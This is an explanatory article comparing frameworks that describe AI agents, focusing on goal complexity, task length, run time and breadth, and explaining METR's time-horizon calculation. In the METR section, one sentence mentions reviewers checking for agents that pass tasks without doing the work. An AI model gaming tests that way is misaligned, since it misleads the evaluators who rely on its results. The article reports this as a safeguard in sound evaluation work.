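# How frameworks for describing AI agents capture the time horizon and breadth of goals

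## What the frameworks describe, and the difference between time and breadth

An AI agent is a computer system that acts towards a goal on somebody's behalf. For example, it might book a flight, while a chatbot would only suggest one. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed frameworks for describing the degree to which a system is an agent. Each framework lists a few properties, or dimensions, such as how complex a goal the system can pursue or how little supervision it needs. To understand what an agent might do, people also need to know how long it keeps working and how broad its goals are. The frameworks touch on both questions, but under different names, and sometimes combine them into one dimension.

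### How a language-model agent works

Most of the AI agents now discussed are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can only write text, so a developer makes it an agent by connecting it to tools (functions that search the web, run code or send email), giving it standing instructions called a system prompt, and running it in a loop. In each round, the model writes out its next step, the surrounding software carries out the tool call (a single use of a tool), and the model receives the result as new text and uses it to choose the following step. *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, describes much the same loop. A run begins with a user's request and ends when the task is complete or when it meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum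 number of rounds. Anthropic uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses the steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed their order in advance.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake that night. Without being told what steps to take, the assistant works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them, and has everything delivered with a printed recipe.

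This is a cake-buying agent mostly because of its instructions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) goes further and treats the prompt as what constitutes an agent, with the model interchangeable in principle. The same model with two different prompts and two different sets of tools makes two agents. Any score therefore applies to the assembled system, and one model may need several scores.

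### From "is it an agent?" to "how much of one?"

The word "agent" is much older than language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model of computing and finds little agreement about its meaning since. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings joked that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field of computing as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes the remark with some sympathy.

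After thirty years, there is still no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, under which an agent accomplishes tasks independently for its user, with Anthropic's, under which the language model has to direct its own process and tool use. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, whether or not it uses tools. A January 2026 framework from Singapore's government, quoted by Raji and Bashir in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges that there is no consensus.

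Treating the matter as one of degree gets round the quarrel. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A system that takes only the topic and comes back with the review is more agentic at the same task, and nobody has to decide at which point between the two an agent appeared. Shavit and colleagues likewise saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their word for the quantity that varies is agenticness, which they define as the degree to which a system can adapt its way to complex goals, in complex environments, with little direct supervision. Bent gives the word a wider sense that fits the other frameworks as well: the degree to which a system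 has the properties that people commonly associate with agents. (Chan and colleagues call it agency.)

Governance was another motive for these frameworks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that rules without gradations will hold very different systems to the same standard, which burdens the harmless ones or leaves the powerful ones under-supervised.

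Anyone drawing up a list or a law still has to decide, yes or no, whether a system counts as an agent. Bent sets a minimum standard (a lasting effect on the surroundings, goal-directed behaviour, and some record of the current state that persists between interactions) and grades only the systems that meet it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to define "agent" in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but to choose which products to include, they used four dimensions as entry tests and admitted only systems that passed all four.

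### Five frameworks and their dimensions

| Framework | Purpose | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | To anticipate harms before more agentic systems come into wide use | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | To propose safety practices for those who develop, deploy and use agents | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution |
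| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | To help developers and policymakers fit oversight to the kind of agent | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |
| Staufer and colleagues, 2026 | To document 30 agents already on the market | Autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction, generality |
| Lassiter and Bent, 2026, with Bent's dimensions of 2025 | To sort existing metrics and benchmarks for agents | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence |

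The frameworks' lists of dimensions are less alike than they look. Only two dimensions refer to time in their names, long-term planning and temporal coherence, and the second is mainly about memory, meaning whether a system keeps a consistent picture of what it is doing from one moment to the next. Shavit and colleagues have no dimension for time but mention long time horizons as one mark of a complex environment. The frameworks differ even more in where they put breadth. Two give it its own dimension, generality, while Lassiter and Bent put generality under learning and adaptation. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from the generality of a system's capabilities, but they count the range of goals a system can achieve as part of goal complexity.

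### Three kinds of long and two kinds of broad

Task length is how long a skilled human would need for the task. A tax return that takes an accountant four hours is a four-hour task, no matter who does it or how fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses task length in its best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it estimates that a model will succeed half the time. METR states in the question-and-answer part of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The parts of a long task must also be connected. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

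Run time is how long an agent works before it stops or a human steps in. A thermostat runs all winter, though nothing it does would take a person more than a moment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives run times for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, could complete tasks nearly five hours long half the time. These figures don't conflict, because METR's measures the difficulty of the work and Anthropic's measure elapsed time. Neither shows how long someone could safely leave an agent alone, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns against reading METR's figure that way.

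Temporal reach is how far into the future the outcomes included in an agent's goal extend. A person can draft a will in an afternoon, but the will is meant to affect what happens decades later. Timing the drafting or estimating its difficulty would not reveal that.

"Broad" can describe an agent's capabilities or its goals. Capability breadth is the range of tasks or domains in which an agent performs to some stated standard, and most of the frameworks call this generality. A handyman who can mend taps, rewire lamps and hang doors has broad capabilities. Goal breadth is the range of outcomes, places and domains that the goal itself covers, regardless of what the agent can do. The same handyman has a very narrow goal when called out to fix a dripping tap. A volunteer whose job is to keep a whole town safe in a flood has a broad goal, even if she can only fill sandbags.

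In tested systems, too, a model may handle long tasks in some domains but only much shorter ones in others. METR (2026) applied its method beyond software and found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A task length given without its domain is therefore weak evidence of how broad a model's abilities are.

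Time and breadth matter to people who assess risk because they change what can go wrong and who would notice. Chan and colleagues connect increasing agency with harms that are delayed or spread across whole systems, and that often fall on people nobody had considered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that goals involving long-term planning make an agent's work hard for humans to check, and that general agents may carry a problem from one sector into another. Some researchers also argue that a wide goal is riskier than a narrow one. If so, an assessor needs to know what the goal covers as well as what the agent can do.

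### An irrigation agent and an office assistant

An agent that waters one orchard for ten years would have a long time horizon but a narrow range of tasks. It can only read the soil sensors and the weather forecast and open and close the valves. Its instructions are to keep the trees healthy and bearing fruit until the tenth harvest, so it may let the soil run dry one spring if deeper roots will help the trees later. An office assistant could instead accept any office task, from minutes and spreadsheets to contract summaries and travel bookings, but have to finish within ten minutes. Its loop then stops, and it carries no goal over to the next request.

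The irrigation agent runs for ten years and the other agent for ten minutes. Their temporal reach differs just as sharply, but only because of how the irrigation agent's instructions are worded. If they had asked only for the right soil moisture each day, the agent would still run for ten years, but its goal would never extend past the evening. The irrigation agent has less capability breadth, since it can do only one job while the other can do the work of a whole office. Goal breadth is small for both, covering a single orchard in one case and a single document at a time in the other.

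Task length is harder to apply. A gardener might need five minutes a day for the watering, or about 300 hours over the decade. But gardeners could take turns using a logbook, so under METR's rule the job looks more like 3,650 tasks of five minutes each. The rule does not settle the case cleanly, because this month's watering depends on last month's. The assistant may take ten minutes to produce a contract summary that would take a lawyer two hours. If the watering is counted as five-minute tasks, the assistant does the longer task, even though it runs for only ten minutes.

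A good framework should distinguish these two and show how they differ. One that combines time and breadth in a single dimension could give both a middling score for opposite reasons. Even a separate dimension for time may not be enough, as Bent's ratings of two more familiar systems suggest. A personal assistant built on a language model scores higher than a robot vacuum cleaner on goal-directed behaviour and on interaction with its environment. But both are rated "intermediate" on temporal coherence, the vacuum cleaner because it stores a map, a cleaning history and the position of its charger. Bent offers these ratings only as illustrations, but they fit the definition of temporal coherence, which is based on what a system remembers and doesn't specify how far ahead its goal extends.

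### Measuring and rating

A score can be measured or rated. Measuring means following a procedure that should give the same answer whoever follows it, such as timing a system or counting its tool calls. In a rating, a person or another language model reads about a system, or watches it, and picks the label that seems to fit best. A weakness of measurement is that the quantity measured is often only a proxy, something observable that stands in for a property nobody can observe directly. Anthropic describes the duration of a turn as an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time without being less independent.

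Ratings usually produce an ordinal scale, which orders levels without fixing the distance between them. Places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may have beaten the third runner by a second or by an hour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality from 0 to 5. Level 1 means mastering one task, such as a single game, and level 2 means mastering a family of related tasks, such as board games. Level 4 covers most domains of human thought, and level 5 covers all of them. The scale doesn't specify whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

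On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Minutes meet this condition, since ten extra minutes is the same amount of time whether the run is short or long, but the property they are used to measure may not. METR notes that doubling its time horizon figure does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways.

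Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores for each group of similar actions. Averaging assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative indicators, which is reasonable when one group averages 8 and another 3, but a gap of a few tenths could come solely from how Claude spaced its scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by reporting an agentic profile, which lists the four scores side by side with no total. Adding them up would require deciding how many levels of generality equal one level of autonomy.

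## Goal complexity: difficulty, number of steps and range of goals

Goal complexity is the only dimension that Shavit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Staufer and colleagues all list under the same name, but they define it differently. Shavit and colleagues include the range of goals a system can achieve, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover that under a separate dimension, generality, and focus on how a goal breaks into parts. Staufer and colleagues needed a quick test for which agents to include in their index, so they ask whether an agent can take a high-level task and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.

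### Two questions in one definition

Shavit and colleagues define goal complexity as how challenging the system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. Under their definition, the goal can include targets for reliability, speed and safety, so booking a flight within a minute is a different goal from booking it by tonight.

A system can rate high on difficulty and low on range, or the reverse. A program that plays Go at champion level does something almost no human can do, but it does only that. An assistant that sets alarms, converts currencies and looks up train times can achieve many goals, all of them easy for a person. The definition has no rule for weighing difficulty against range, so two raters could follow it faithfully and rank these systems in opposite orders. Shavit and colleagues compare a system that correctly answers analytical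 questions about programming and law with a classifier that can only label the same questions "law" or "programming". Their example doesn't show how to weigh difficulty against range, because the first system's work is both harder and more varied.

The same paper describes agenticness as "conceptually distinct" from the generality of a system's capabilities. But goal complexity, one of the four components of agenticness, includes the range of goals a system can achieve. Suppose an agent that prepares tax returns is also taught to translate contracts, a job of about the same difficulty. Only its generality has been changed, but its wider range of goals increases its goal complexity and therefore its agenticness. If "distinct" means independent, the two statements contradict each other.

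A weaker reading makes them consistent: agenticness is distinct from generality but still increases with it. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but can't act on anything is very general and barely agentic. Shavit and colleagues add that gains in generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent, which fits this reading. But then every agenticness score already includes some breadth of capability, and reporting agenticness and generality side by side counts that breadth twice. Breadth also enters through environmental complexity, which they illustrate by ranking a system that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess.

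Measuring difficulty by human standards, as the first half does, needs some care as well. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for agents that work in a computer's command line, accepts difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point. But it warns that language models' abilities are very uneven, and that a text menu most people find straightforward can stop an agent completely. Human difficulty can still be a reasonable way to describe a goal, but an agent with a high score may fail at goals that people find much easier.

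### Six levels, from no goal to self-made goals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from the intuition that turning off a light switch is easier than finding a suitable life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a country. They compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder with its size, the number of steps to the exit, the number of choices at each junction, and any need to do several things in parallel. Their goal complexity scale runs from GC.0 to GC.5.

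| Level | What the agent can do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, none | Pursues no goal, and so is not an agent | |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | There is a goal |
| GC.2, low | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | The route gets more complicated |
| GC.3, intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | The goal has parts |
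| GC.4, high | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order, and that may be hard in themselves | The parts affect one another |
| GC.5, unbounded | Does all of this, generates goals of its own without limit, and interprets underspecified objectives | The agent supplies or completes the goal |

Up to GC.4, the levels describe the structure of the goals an agent can pursue. GC.5 adds two abilities that have little to do with structure, one concerning where goals come from and the other how the agent interprets a vague request. An agent could have either ability without being good at hard goals. For example, the assistant that bought ingredients for "a good chocolate cake" had to decide what "good" meant, but didn't have to balance dozens of difficult subgoals. The scale has no level for an agent that has one of these abilities but is poor at hard goals,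 because GC.5 also requires the abilities described at every lower level.

None of the levels mentions time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some definitions of an agent stress planning over a long time horizon, while others accept any objective, however long it takes. They propose goal complexity as the crucial characteristic. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) borrows their four dimensions but describes goal complexity as including the ability to plan and execute over long time horizons. Under that description, a high score could come from an intricate goal or merely from a long one.

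Breadth also affects Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of goal complexity, even though they have a separate dimension, generality, for it. They put AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, at GC.2 because it has one goal, winning, and reaches it through a complex sequence of moves. They put ChatGPT-3.5 higher, at GC.3, because it responds sensibly to "a range of complicated requests". Yet they add that it lacks the reasoning needed to break requests into subtasks once the goals become complex enough, and breaking goals down is the skill that defines GC.3. The first half of Shavit and colleagues' definition concerns how hard a goal would be for a human. By that measure, AlphaGo would rank above ChatGPT-3.5, since beating the world's best Go players is much harder than answering most questions put to a chatbot.

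Bent's levels for the same property also mix several criteria. The lowest level requires basic adaptive behaviour "within a narrow domain", which partly concerns breadth, and the highest requires the agent to form abstract goals.

### Counting steps and drawing trees

The simplest proxy Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest is plan length, the number of steps needed to reach the goal. They propose comparing it with what humans need for similar tasks and cite METR's work as an example, although METR measures the time a skilled human takes rather than the number of steps.

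Human time and the number of steps don't always rise together. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. For each task they recorded the time a human would need and the number of tool calls they expected in a correct solution, because a pilot study had shown that the two can diverge significantly between domains. They then tested ten open-source models. The average share of a software task that agents completed fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 over the same range.

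A request's wording doesn't show how many steps it will take. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates phone apps, gives the example "Book me a ticket", a four-word request that can take more than ten steps on a real screen. Before anyone runs a task, its plan length is therefore a rater's judgment. In this report, a language model predicts the likely path for each request, and experts then correct the estimate.

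The number of steps in a task can be counted after a run, but the count depends on who did the work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents carrying out the same 16 office tasks. The average human recording contained 5,831 actions. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and joining pairs of quick clicks into double clicks, reduced the average to 981. The agents averaged 34. Part of the gap comes from the agents' tools, since an agent can enter a whole file in one action while a person types it phrase by phrase. None of the three counts is a better measure of task length than the others.

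The number of steps in a plan does not fully measure a goal's complexity. Sending the same invitation to 500 people takes 500 steps, but the goal is simple. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest hierarchical planning, which arranges a goal as a tree, with the broad goal at the top, subgoals in the middle, and actions that the agent can carry out directly at the bottom.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measures the depth and breadth of a plan. It represents each tool call as a point, with arrows from the calls that have to come first. Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain where each call has to wait for the one before. Breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth, which gives the average number that could run in parallel. This breadth is a property of the plan and is unrelated to capability breadth or goal breadth. The paper's example is the question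 of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. An agent could find the parent company, look up its workforce, look up Google's, and compare the two. The plan has four calls and a depth of three, so its breadth is 4/3.

### One trip, cut three ways

Suppose the office assistant from the previous section receives the request "Get Maria to the conference in Lyon and home again for under 600 euros." It might divide the work like this:

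- Book the train: look up the conference times, find a train out, find a train back, buy the tickets.
- Book the hotel: list the hotels near the venue, compare prices, reserve a room.
- Get the trip approved: add up the costs, fill in the form, send it to Maria's manager.

The goal can be divided into three subgoals or ten steps. If each step takes five clicks or entries, it takes fifty actions. Renaming 60 holiday photos by the date they were taken has only one subgoal and two steps, reading the dates and changing the names, but it takes 120 actions if the agent handles each photo separately.

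| Where one stops cutting | Maria's trip | Renaming 60 photos |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | 3 | 1 |
| Steps | 10 | 2 |
| Single actions | 50 | 120 |

The trip is more complex than renaming the photos at the first two cuts but less complex at the third, so even the order of two goals can depend on where the person drawing the tree stops. Better tools would also change the figures. A short script could rename all the photos in a single tool call, and a good booking service might reduce the trip to three calls.

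Khanal and colleagues fix the number of subtasks in advance, dividing every task into three to six, whether it takes a human five minutes or more than two hours. When repairing a slow database query, for example, an agent gets 25% of the marks for finding the cause, 35% for a fix that reduces the number of queries, and the rest for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. This works well for giving partial credit, but the number of subtasks can't show which tasks are bigger.

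The tree for Maria's trip also leaves out the budget. Spending more on the train leaves less for the hotel, so the assistant has to balance two branches against each other. This balancing separates GC.4 from GC.3, but it adds no steps. The tree would also look the same whether the conference were next week or next year.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would account for the budget under objectives and constraints. Their example is a drone that has to search as much ground as possible while using little energy and avoiding hazards. They say that a goal of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen" is more complex than X alone. For goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, a constraint can't make the task easier, since any plan that gets Maria to Lyon for under 600 euros also gets her to Lyon. But a constraint may add no difficulty, as with a limit of 60,000 euros, which would still count as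 one constraint. When the goal is to find the best of something, a constraint can even make the task easier, because the cheapest hotel on one street is easier to find than the cheapest in the city. The number of constraints also depends on the wording. "Avoid hazards" is one constraint, but listing power lines, trees and other drones separately makes three.

### Measuring a goal in bits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest two measures from information theory, which might seem to offer a way to avoid these choices. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would let the program be much shorter than the record itself.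 For a goal, the measure would be the length of the shortest description of the goal and of what counts as achieving it.

A goal with a very short description can have unlimited reach. In "Keep this lamp lit for N days", stating the number takes about log₂ N bits, which is roughly 10 bits for a thousand days and 20 for a million. "Keep this lamp lit for ever" needs no number. Broad goals can also have short descriptions. "Feed everyone on Earth" is much shorter than a seating plan for 80 wedding guests, though the seating plan concerns only one room on one evening.

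"Feed everyone on Earth" takes about as few words to describe as "feed one person". Both descriptions assume the reader knows what food and people are, but spelling this out would add about the same amount to each, so the difference in length would still be tiny. Description length also doesn't track difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

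There is also no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program could calculate it for any string. A second program could then go through all possible strings in order, use the first program to find one whose complexity was over a billion bits, and print it. The second program would consist of the first plus a few extra instructions, perhaps a few million bits in total, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. If the first program were enormous, the same argument would work with a number larger than a billion, which takes little extra space to write. A compression program, such as one that makes zip files, can show that a string's shortest description is at most a certain length, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter one exists.

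The second measure is Shannon entropy, which describes how unpredictable a random source is. If the source can produce several outputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates the difference between Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, however complicated the messages are. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between switching on a lamp and negotiating a peace treaty therefore has a goal entropy of one bit, and an agent that always negotiates peace treaties has a goal entropy of zero. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes Kolmogorov as saying that one advantage of his measure was that it applied to individual objects without requiring a probability distribution.

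Entropy could help describe the variety of goals that people give an agent, though it can't measure the complexity of a single goal. If an office assistant receives eight kinds of request equally often, the entropy is three bits. If nine in ten requests are of one kind and the other seven kinds share the rest equally, it is about 0.75 bits. This measure is closer to the second half of Shavit and colleagues' definition than to anything in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels. It would reflect the range of what users ask for, which may be narrower than the range of what the system could do, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as one kind of request.

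### P, NP and the trouble with single goals

Computational complexity theory groups problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² for an input of size n. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution within such a bound. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nobody knows whether the reverse is true.

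Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that goals at GC.1 typically correspond to problems in P, and those at GC.3 and GC.4 often to problems in NP. For GC.5 they name problems beyond the usual classes, such as undecidable ones. Lassiter and Bent, who reproduce the scale, assign P to GC.2 as well. The five levels therefore share three labels, which don't distinguish GC.1 from GC.2 or GC.3 from GC.4.

A more serious difficulty is that P and NP classify families of problems, and Maria's trip to Lyon is a single case. "Given any list of cities and the distances between them, is there a round trip shorter than a given length?" is a family, so one can ask how the work grows as the list gets longer. A single case has no such growth rate. For any single case, a trivial program can print the correct answer, and the class is the same even if finding that answer took years.

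AlphaGo is at GC.2, the level that Lassiter and Bent match to the complexity class P, but this match is hard to justify. Go on the usual 19 by 19 board is a single finite game, so one has to generalise it to boards of every size to give it a complexity class. Deciding who can force a win is then at least as hard as any problem in NP. The label for GC.5, the top level, is "undecidable", which is stranger still, because no algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem correctly, and so no computer program could reach that level by solving one.

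Even for whole families of problems, complexity classes predict little about how hard a problem is for a language model. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve standard computing problems, on lists of 10 to 100 items, and counted the tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) they used. The rank correlation between theoretical complexity and tokens used ranged from 0.008 to 0.213 across the five models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that problems with higher theoretical complexity always took more tokens. To get half its answers right, one model needed more tokens on sorting, which ordinary algorithms do very quickly, than on subset sum, a problem at least as hard as any in NP. Sorting requires a long answer that a single mistake can make wrong, while the models could often solve subset sum by trying a few promising combinations. The models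 had to work without tools, but with code they could have sorted each list in one tool call.

Wu and colleagues propose a measure based on a model's accuracy when it must answer after a given number of tokens. A problem counts as complex if accuracy stays low until the model has written a great deal. Different models rank problems in much the same order on this measure (average correlation 0.834), but they do so equally well when complexity is measured by counting the tokens in a model's reasoning (0.836). The new measure has a clearer advantage when the wording of the prompt varies. It only works for problems with a known correct answer, so it would be hard to apply to a goal such as "find a suitable life partner".

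### Complexity from recorded work

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measure that works on ordinary tasks. They analysed 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and gathered the available recordings of agents attempting them. Their measure is the number of steps in a workflow. They reject human completion time because it mixes the difficulty of the task with the ability of the person, and raw action counts because those depend on the agent's tools.

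They take their method of finding these steps from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which has the same first author. Software compares successive screenshots and cuts the recording wherever the picture changes sharply, for example from a spreadsheet to a code editor. A language model then merges neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose, so that widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders become "apply formatting to data sheet". The model keeps grouping pieces into larger ones, writing a goal for each, until one piece covers the whole task. The result is a tree much like the one for Maria's trip.

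For any item v in the tree, the formula is

complexity(v) = |G ∩ Desc(v)|.

The formula counts the finest workflow steps below v, where Desc(v) is everything below v and G is the set of the finest workflow steps in the tree. If the software stopped cutting where the list above does, booking Maria's train would score 4 and the whole trip would score 10. The procedure uses the same rules for every recording, which a person drawing trees by hand would struggle to do, but this doesn't make its stopping point the correct one.

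Wang and colleagues define task complexity as the number and organisation of the skills and steps that a task requires, but their formula leaves out the organisation. To explain this, they cite the management researcher Robert Wood, who in 1986 divided task complexity into the number of steps, the dependence between them, and the amount of change and uncertainty. They measure only the number of steps because the other two are hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions. Two tasks with ten steps each therefore get the same score, even if the steps of one are independent and the steps of the other must all share a budget of 600 euros.

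The authors then use complexity to define autonomy. SR(k) is the share of tasks of complexity k at which an agent succeeds, and H is a success rate that the user chooses, such as 80%:

Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}.

An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it still succeeds often enough. This measures what the agent can do, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by how much a human has to supervise it. The formula works well if the success rate falls steadily as tasks get more complex. Otherwise, an agent that completes 85% of nine-step tasks but only 60% of three-step ones gets an autonomy of 9. This could happen in practice, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

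To check the measure, the paper reports showing a language model descriptions of two tasks from neighbouring levels and asking whether the higher-level one was more complex. Its answers matched the step count in 82.6% of comparisons, where guessing would match about half. The paper mentions a sample of ten pairs, presumably for each level or benchmark, since ten comparisons couldn't produce 82.6%. This result supports the order of the levels in most cases. However, "more complex" here means that a person planning the task would expect it to take more steps, so the check compares one step count with an estimate of another and doesn't test difficulty. The paper also concludes that tasks on the same level are about equally complex, which doesn't follow, because tasks within a level can differ widely even if those on the next level are usually more complex.

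Their own sample tasks give reason for doubt. Writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4, while trying to find instructions in a model's documentation file is at level 8. The trees come from recordings of agents at work, so a search that went badly may have produced more steps than programming that went well. The count would then partly reflect how the agent behaved.

Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks had a complexity of 6 or less, so the benchmarks offered little evidence about longer work in other fields. Software engineering was among the areas where agents did best, but success there dropped sharply as complexity rose. The recorded agents were tested by early 2026, and newer ones will do better. The paper's practical advice depends less on which models were tested. A user who wants 80% reliability on a task such as implementing a reinforcement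 learning algorithm, which has a complexity of 14, should look up how agents perform at that level and, if they fall short, divide the task into simpler ones.

A count of steps doesn't measure how long an agent pursues a goal. If the irrigation agent's daily round has three steps, ten years of rounds would count as 10,950 steps if the software counted every day separately, but only 3 if it merged the repetitions.

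## Long-term planning: task length, run time and what they leave out

Only one of the five frameworks has a separate dimension for long-term planning. Chan and colleagues define it as the degree to which designers have built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both. Shavit and colleagues treat long horizons as a feature of the environment, so an agent that copes with them scores higher on environmental complexity.

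### Dependent decisions and distant predictions

A chess program makes decisions that depend on one another, such as giving up a pawn on move 12 to prepare an attack on move 20, but the whole game may last only ten minutes. A climate model that forecasts sea levels for the year 2100 covers a much longer period but makes no decisions. Under "and/or", both can count as long-term planners, so someone who saw only the rating couldn't tell which kind of system it described.

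Predicting far ahead is also different from having a distant goal. The irrigation agent may read a ten-day weather forecast to decide how much to water this morning, even if its only goal is moist soil by tonight. An agent that aims at a harvest ten years away might follow a planting calendar and predict nothing. A high rating for prediction therefore doesn't show that an agent's goals are long-term.

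Chan and colleagues keep run time out of their definition of agency. They quote Bekey's 2005 definition of autonomy, under which a machine is autonomous if it can operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Many factory robots meet that standard, but Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they make.

The definition concerns what designers built or trained a system to do. That suits a chess program, but developers offer the same language model for many uses, and a rater can learn little from its training about how well it will plan in any one of them. The rater can instead test how much connected work an agent completes before it fails. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to do this.

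### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to express AI test results in hours of human work, a unit people already understand. METR has kept the method and enlarged the set of tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear success criteria that a computer can check.

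METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the professionals earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

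Each agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. Each attempt either passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent found a way to pass without doing the work. The suite that METR (2026) described in March had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so sixteen variants of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks.

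The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, as the logarithm of the task length rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and the slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, (t/h)^β is 1 for any slope, so p is one half and h is the 50% time horizon.

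The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, 1 + (t/h)^β has to equal 1/0.8, or 1.25, so (t/h)^β is 0.25 and

80% time horizon = h × 0.25^(1/β).

Suppose two agents both have a 50% time horizon (h) of eight hours, but one has a slope (β) of 1 and the other has a slope of 0.5. Multiplying h by 0.25^(1/β) gives their 80% horizons, which are two hours (8 × 1/4) for the first agent and half an hour (8 × 1/16) for the second.

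| Task length | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
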